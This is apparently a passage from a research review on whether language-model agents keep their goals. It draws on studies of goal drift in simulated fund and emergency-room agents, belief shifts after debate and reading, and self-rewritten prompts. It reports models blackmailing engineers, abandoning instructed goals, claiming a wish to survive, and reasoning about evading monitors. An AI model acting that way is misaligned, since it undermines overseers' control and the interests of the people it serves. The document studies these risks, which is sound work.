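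Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about training in general. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found narrow effects when they trained on examples close to the test. How widely a change spreads helps to show what has changed. A planner can use a goal with almost any belief, so a new goal should affect choices in many kinds of situation. If a model stops blackmailing engineers but misbehaves as before elsewhere, it has probably learned a new response and kept whatever goals it had.

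Training for good behaviour can change beliefs too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave a psychological questionnaire to Llama 3.1 70B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After the training, the model rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. This training uses mostly examples and people's preferences between responses, and presumably nobody intended it to teach the model that the world is dangerous.

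The same researchers tried a prompt expressing a contemplative outlook, which made eight models rate the world as safer and improved their responses to harmful requests. One of the four principles in the prompt was "boundless care", so the prompt supplied a value along with the beliefs, and the result does not show that beliefs about the world alone can change a value.

These results are evidence against a clean separation between goals and beliefs, because training that targets either beliefs or conduct sometimes changes the other. But models still appear to try to help after researchers implant new facts, and they still refuse requests after training changes their beliefs about themselves. A model's goals may therefore be partly distinct from its beliefs, but the results fit equally well if its goals just happen to be unrelated to the beliefs researchers have chosen to change.

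### Telling a changed goal from a changed belief about means

The missing control is to hold fixed what the model believes about the consequences of its options and check whether training has still changed its choices. Smith and colleagues recommend a similar test for deception, which is to put a model in closely matched scenarios that differ in what it believes and measure how its actions change. They compare this with testing a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden. If the dog is trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, it should give up when the owner is clearly sceptical, but if it has only learned that whining opens doors, it will go on whining.

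For a model that says "I don't know" too often, the control could be a bet with stated odds, such as drawing a ball from an urn in which seven of the ten balls win. The model scores 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for declining. The stakes are the same as in the quiz, but the model's opinion of its own ability is irrelevant.

| What training changed | On factual questions | On the bet |
|---|---|---|
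| Confidence in its own answers | Abstains more | Bets as before |
| How much it minds a loss | Abstains more | Bets less |
| A habit of saying "I don't know" | Abstains more | Bets as before |

Rewording the option to "pass" would help separate the first and last rows, because a habit of speech should weaken when the words change. An urn is a better choice than another person's quiz answers, because Wu and colleagues found that their training also changed the models' judgments about other people. A model that rates its own ability as low might therefore rate a partner's as low too.

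A similar control would help with the blackmail scenario. Suppose a model stops blackmailing engineers after reading thousands of stories about admirable AIs. It may have acquired a goal that rules out blackmail, or it may have concluded from the stories that blackmail tends to fail. Researchers could test this by making the model believe that the threat is certain to work and that nobody would find out. A model with a new goal should still decline, while one that had only changed its belief about whether blackmail works should start again.

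The control works only if the model believes what the researchers tell it. A line in the prompt may only make the model act as if the claim were true, so it would be better to implant the belief by training on synthetic documents. But the extra training might itself disturb the goal. To measure how much of any change came from the training alone, researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same number of documents about an irrelevant topic. However, Smith and colleagues warn that in the worst case, current models may have no determinate beliefs and goals for such an experiment to find.

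### Confining learning to chosen parameters

A designer might try to protect a goal from revision by keeping new learning away from the weights that store it. Several methods already confine learning to some of a model's parameters, but none that researchers have applied to beliefs has protected a goal this way.

Wu and colleagues used one such method, low-rank adaptation. If a layer of the original network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the adapted layer computes

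output = Wx + BAx

Training adjusts only the small matrices A and B and leaves the original weights W frozen. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way still came to say "I don't know" to questions they could answer. The frozen weights had different effects because they were processing different activations. Wu and colleagues could also reproduce part of the change without new weights, by adding a single direction to the activations of a model that hadn't had this training. The largest shifts produced this way were 30 to 60 per cent as big as those from training. A goal stored in frozen weights could therefore stop playing its role in the model's behaviour, even though the weights themselves hadn't changed.

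Direct editing changes only the components of a model linked to a particular fact. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, editing often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest. If researchers can't yet confine a coherent belief about cakes to chosen components, they are unlikely to know which components to protect to preserve a goal.

Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies a way to isolate potentially dangerous knowledge in particular modules of a language model, which developers can switch on or off to control what the model knows. This is the closest thing to a designed boundary between goals and beliefs. It suggests that training can store some of what a model learns separately if developers design for it from the start. But the modules hold knowledge, and a separate module would not be enough for a goal. The rest of the model would also have to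 use the goal in planning, and later learning elsewhere in the model would have to leave the goal's effects unchanged.

As with the robot's encapsulated evaluator, later learning could change those effects even if the goal's parameters stayed the same. Suppose a module scores outcomes with the fixed weights (1, 0), and the model represents a delivered parcel by the activations (10, 0). The score is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. If the model then learns more about logistics and its representation of a delivered parcel shifts to (6, 8), the module will give the same outcome a score of 6. To keep the score at 10, the designer would also have to keep the representation fixed, which would limit what the model could learn about parcels.

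## How well language model agents keep a goal during a task

A goal protected from training would still be vulnerable while an agent works. During a task, a language model's weights usually stay fixed, but its context (the text it processes before each step) keeps growing. The context typically begins with a system prompt, in which a developer states the goal. It then fills with messages, news, tool results and a record of the agent's earlier actions. When an agent's behaviour departs from its stated goal over the course of a task, researchers call it goal drift.

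*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a kind of dilution. The task description becomes a smaller part of the context, and the agent increasingly acts to stay consistent with recent events. An agent could lose its goal this way without learning anything that counts against the goal. It could also drift because it read something that gave it a reason to. Most experiments measure only what agents do, so these causes are hard to tell apart.

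### A simulated fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock the agent could buy favoured one of these goals over the other.

For 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, all favouring the other goal. None of these messages told it to change its goal. If it began to drift from that goal, it also received news articles praising the fund's new direction.

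To score drift, the researchers compared each run with one that had no pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it scored 0.2. The four models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to seek profit scored 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other goal.

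The agents had more trouble when they had to switch goals. In another version, the main goal was to cut emissions, but the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion. The longer this phase lasted, the worse most agents were at returning to their main goal. They failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and kept its goal almost perfectly after 64 quarters.

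Arike and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Distance from the prompt.** They replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance alone does not explain the effect. Meaningless filler may dilute a task description less than months of relevant business would, however.
- **Copying.** They replaced everything the agent had done in the temporary phase with random strings. The more of these the context contained, the higher the drift scores.
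- **Reasoning about the goal.** They let the weakest agent continue a record written by the strongest, and the reverse. The weak agent drifted less than usual and the strong one more, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

They conclude that agents drift mainly because they match patterns in the context, but call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings never calls its trading tools, so it gets the highest possible drift score even though it doesn't favour the other goal. The test therefore shows that agents copy their context, but not that copying leads them to pursue a different goal.

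### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, mainly with profit as the goal. They scored the agent's whole portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

If a fund has $100 million, with $70 million in suitable stocks and $30 million in unsuitable ones, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 30)/100 = 0.3. When a fund is fully invested, its drift equals the share of its money in unsuitable stocks.

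Apart from minor fluctuations, every newer model scored zero throughout 30 quarters of pressure. Menon and colleagues then gave these models a 30-quarter record in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had drifted, and let them manage the fund for ten more quarters under the same prompt. Several of them drifted too. The researchers also ran two tests of obedience. In one, they let a model seek profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its system prompt without announcement to make reducing emissions the goal. In the other, a user message directly contradicted the system prompt.

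| Model | After taking over a drifted fund | Adopted the goal in the rewritten prompt | Followed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Yes | Rarely |
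| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually | More often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted to some extent | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | No | More often than any but the GPT models |

How well a model obeyed its system prompt poorly predicted whether it would drift from its goal. Qwen3 followed the system prompt fairly well when a user contradicted it, but readily adopted another agent's drift. In the same conflict between user and system prompt, Gemini followed the user, yet it had no difficulty with a rewritten prompt.

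The rewritten prompt also makes it unclear what counts as keeping a goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit after the researchers replaced that goal. They count this as a failure, but an agent whose final goal was profit would have done the same. With reasoning on, the model generally detected the change, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

Menon and colleagues also repeated the goal-switching test with emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the main one. When the newer models ran the whole task themselves, they recognised when the temporary phase had ended, and most drifted little afterwards, though Qwen3 and both versions of Claude had more difficulty. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini run the temporary phase and the ten quarters after it before handing the fund to the newer models. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini with reasoning consistently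 reduced drift to zero within ten quarters when the temporary phase had lasted 16 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 did so when it had lasted 32. GPT-5.1 was the only model that was resilient in all the trading tests.

Most of the others correctly named profit as their current goal and spent each new budget on profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already had. Keeping those stocks can produce a high drift score even if every new purchase is correct. Suppose an agent puts $10 million a quarter into low-emission stocks for 32 quarters, then $10 million a quarter into profitable ones for ten, and prices don't change. Its drift is 320/420, or about 0.76. If the first phase lasts only 16 quarters, its drift is 160/260, or about 0.62. Some of the extra drift after longer phases may therefore reflect the size of the old portfolio rather than weaker adherence to the goal.

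Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. They put pressure on the agent with reports of patients dying, complaints about waiting times and warnings of criminal charges. They measured drift as the share of possible ordering mistakes the agent made in its queue. Most of the newer models kept to the instruction, though Gemini without reasoning and Claude with reasoning drifted somewhat. When models took over a queue from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3 still showed notable drift. When the record included a switch of goals, Gemini without reasoning also failed to recover fully.

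Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and a queue does not hold years of old investments, so agents may have found the queue easier to correct. The researchers ran only five simulations per condition for the queue task, compared with ten for trading. Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

An agent that buys the wrong stocks may have learned something relevant to its goal, copied a pattern, or reinterpreted an unclear instruction. Menon and colleagues' published transcripts include a plausible example of each.

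| Possible explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| It learned something that bears on its goal | GPT-4o mini identified the fastest-growing stock, then bought a greener one, citing criticism of the fund | Keep the news and emails, and remove the earlier trades |
| It copied a pattern | Qwen3 took over a drifted fund and carried on describing its "commitment to sustainability" | Keep the earlier trades, and remove the news and emails |
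| It reinterpreted an unclear instruction | Qwen3 named stocks that it ought to sell, but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell | Reword the instruction |

An agent pursuing profit should take bad publicity into account if it threatens profits, just as the delivery robot takes account of a broken bridge. The trading prompt leaves little room for this because it describes the analysts' forecasts as accurate and instructs the agent to decide purely on that basis. But if an agent concluded from a report of polluted groundwater that profit was not worth the damage, and invested accordingly, a belief would have revised its goal. GPT-4o mini's remarks about criticism could reflect either kind of reasoning, and a model's account of its own motives may be unreliable.

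An agent can copy a pattern without forming any view about whether the pattern is good, so copying differs from revision by belief. The takeover results favour copying as the explanation. The newer models had ignored the emails and news when they managed the fund from the start, and they drifted only after the researchers added a record of someone else's drifting trades. However, the record also contained praise for the fund's new direction, so a model might have formed the belief that the fund's managers now wanted a different policy.

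A change to the prompt provides direct evidence that unclear instructions caused some of the drift. An earlier version told agents to use their whole quarterly budget for profit but didn't mention stocks they already owned. GPT-5 mini drifted under this version when it took over from GPT-4o mini, but consistently returned to the goal once the prompt said that the whole budget included existing investments. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini without reasoning did a little worse.

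An agent whose final goal is to carry out its instructions keeps that goal when it revises its beliefs about what the instructions mean, like the robot whose goal is to do what the engineer intended. The same may be true of an agent that obeys a user over its system prompt, if it takes the latest message as the best guide to what people want from it. But Menon and colleagues point out that an unclear prompt also lets a model choose the reading that suits its existing preferences.

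These experiments contain few clear cases of a new belief changing an agent's goal. The emergency room experiment comes closest to testing this, because a report that patients are dying bears directly on whether the goal is worth pursuing. Most of the newer models kept sorting patients by insurance. If they took the reports seriously, their goal withstood a belief that should have counted heavily against it, which is concerning. They may also have treated the hospital as fictional, in which case the reports gave them little reason to change course.

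### What talking and reading do to a model's opinions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied models' opinions, including moral ones. They asked a model for its position before and after giving it something to do. They also gave it tasks in which its choice of tool implied a position. For example, a model that supported veganism might choose a vegan restaurant.

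Some models spent ten rounds debating a model from another company about moral dilemmas or whether to comply with risky requests. Others answered political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words written by a political or historical figure. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's position changed.

| Model | Stated view, after debate | Tool choice, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Tool choice, after reading |
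|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

GPT-5 changed its stated view even more often when another model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, doing so in 72.7 per cent of cases. Not every change was for the worse. Claude tended to refuse risky requests, and its refusals often convinced the other model that a request was harmful.

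Models that researched a topic on the web changed their stated views less than models that read at length. GPT-5 changed its stated view after web research in only 1.7 per cent of cases. Geng and colleagues suggest that research had less effect because the agents collect short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons. Small changes are hard to interpret because a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, even with nothing in between.

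These results bear on goals because many of the questions concerned what people ought to do. On the anti-Humean view, someone who changes their mind about what is good should also change what they want. The models' choices followed their stated views to some extent, but the two often didn't match. After debate, Claude changed its tool choices in far more cases than its stated views, while DeepSeek changed its stated views in far more cases than its tool choices. When one model tried to persuade another, stated views shifted within the first few rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation continued. If a single belief about what is good had controlled both, their changes should have matched more closely.

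It isn't clear that the arguments changed the models' minds. Geng and colleagues replaced the sentences most relevant to each political question with a placeholder. Grok 4 shifted in 90 per cent of cases after reading full conservative texts chosen for this test, and in 83 to 90 per cent with up to 200 relevant sentences hidden. Geng and colleagues infer that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. That is plausible, but a book of 80,000 words has several thousand sentences, and the remaining ones could still have made a case for the author's outlook. A model might also have matched its answers to the text it had just read without adopting any new belief.

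The study shows that opinions a developer might rely on to guide an agent's choices can shift during ordinary use, even though the weights stay the same. It doesn't show that arguments can make an agent abandon a goal, because no one had given these models a goal to keep.

### Models that rewrite their own prompts

An agent can change its own system prompt during a task if it has permission to edit it. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models this permission. In each run, the model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or declared that it was finished. Each model had three runs with each of three instructions (become better, become happier, or do whatever it liked), for 54 runs in all.

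The two Claude models stopped rewriting in every run, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov let another continue for 101 rounds. The models' stated values stayed fairly stable throughout. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, starting with the first prompt the model wrote. None of the models adopted deception, manipulation or power-seeking as a value.

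Particular values could still disappear. Stroganov tracked words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs a model dropped at least one of these groups after including it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt to eight words about truth, curiosity and thinking together, with no explicit mention of being helpful. Models mentioned the user in 99 per cent of the prompts they wrote when instructed to become better, but in only 31 per cent of those they wrote when instructed to become happier.

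A stable list of values is weak evidence of a stable goal, because a prompt may have little effect on what a model does. To check this, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated answers under the prompts before and after a revision. The same model judged the answers without being told which prompt had produced each one. For GPT-4o, none of 20 revisions made a reliable difference. GPT-5.1 rated the answer under the old prompt better eight times and the answer under the new prompt better three times, with seven ties.

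The values probably lasted because the models' weights didn't change. Stroganov also asked the original models about their values directly, and each of the five still available had written prompts closer to its own answers than to any other model's. Each revision was therefore something like a person rewriting their list of principles while their character stayed the same. The test was also mild, since the models talked only with copies of themselves and nobody tried to convince them that honesty or curiosity was a mistake.

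### Whether an agent could reason its way to another goal

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher with a background in neuroscience, thinks that a capable agent might change its view of its goal without anyone trying to persuade it. In *The alignment stability problem*, Herd suggests that a system which keeps learning will probably come to understand its goals differently. He has since applied the idea to language model agents. His argument runs roughly like this:

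1. An agent that carries out long tasks has to reason about its goals, including which subgoals to pursue and what the user meant.
2. No sharp line separates this from reasoning about its top-level goal, so a capable agent will eventually do that too.
3. The agent doesn't know exactly what its top-level goal is. Training left the goal implicit in the weights, and several descriptions fit the agent's behaviour.
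4. When the agent thinks this through, it may settle on a description that its developers didn't intend, especially if it imagines situations unlike any in its training.
5. It can act on this conclusion and remember it.
6. So it may come to pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, although nobody has retrained it.

Step 1 is the least controversial, at least for agents that manage long projects. A simple agent might be able to follow a fixed plan, but it would be less useful.

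Step 2 seems to conflict with Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to protect its final goals. An agent whose goal is to fetch coffee won't fetch it any sooner by asking whether it should have a different goal. Herd accepts this but replies that an agent can fail by misunderstanding its goal, so it has reason to work out what the goal means. Developers could also discourage agents from questioning their goals. Training on tasks already penalises agents that stray from the task, and a monitor could read an agent's written reasoning. Herd expects these measures to delay the problem more than prevent it. Training discourages a habit only as often as the habit appears in training, and an agent that remembers its conclusions might need to evade these measures only once.

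An obvious objection to step 3 is that the agent can look up its goal, which would seem to leave it nothing to discover. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes agents that store their goals as readable text, much like the delivery robot's file, and make and update plans based on their beliefs. But somebody still has to interpret the text, as the trouble over existing investments showed, and such an agent could still ask why it does what the text says, since it does so only because training made that likely. Another possibility is that the agent has no top-level goal to find. Herd finds it plausible that an agent would conclude this, but doubts that it would keep that view. A request to pursue something to the best of its ability could give it a reason to become more committed to a goal.

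One objection to step 4 is that thinking about a goal is different from changing it. People can understand why they get thirsty and wish they didn't, but they can't decide to stop. Herd answers with the example of hunger strikers, who still feel hungry but act on a goal they adopted through reasoning. Their hunger is still a desire for food, but it has much less influence on what they do. The example shows that an adopted goal can override a built-in one, though hunger strikers usually have other strong desires behind their decision.

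A well-meaning agent might also settle on a well-meaning description of its goal. Kind children rarely become cruel adults, and Herd notes that most people who gain or lose a religion still seem to want to help others. He doubts that this stability carries over to language models, because people have innate social drives that keep working while they think, as Byrnes describes in his account of the brain. Anthropic's experiments give some reason for more optimism, since training Claude on the reasons behind its values improved its conduct in unfamiliar situations. But in those tests Claude did not have to reflect at length on what its goal really was.

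As for step 5, a model with fixed weights loses its conclusions at the end of a session unless it can store them. Herd replies that developers are adding memory to agents because it makes them more useful. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers keep putting the original goal back into the context, and let an agent revise it only through a separate, slower process, which might involve asking a person. Reminders should help against dilution and copying, but they might do less against an agent that remembers the instruction and has decided that it isn't the real goal.

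When Herd made this argument in 2025, he had found no experiment that tested it directly. He relied partly on anecdotes, such as long conversations in which GPT-4o began to claim that it was conscious and wanted to survive. Users' questions had led up to these claims, and the model may have been role-playing. In the later trading tests, reasoning often helped models notice and return to the goal in their prompt, but the task had clear instructions and gave them little reason to consider where the goal came from.

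Herd also suggests that an agent that reflects on competing goals might rank them and then try to keep the ranking fixed. Stroganov's Claude models settled quickly on a description of themselves, but Gemini 3 Pro, told to make itself happier, cycled through characters such as a weaver and a gardener and found fault with each. Reflection may produce a lasting view of a goal in some models and continual revision in others, though it is unclear whether these prompts tell us anything about goals.

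If an agent's new description of its goal is correct, its final goal has not changed. The agent has learned what it was already pursuing, and its developers were wrong about what they had trained. If the description is wrong and the agent plans from it anyway, the agent is acting on a false belief about its goal instead of on the goal itself. Researchers could try to distinguish these cases by checking whether the new description predicts the choices the agent made before it began to reflect.
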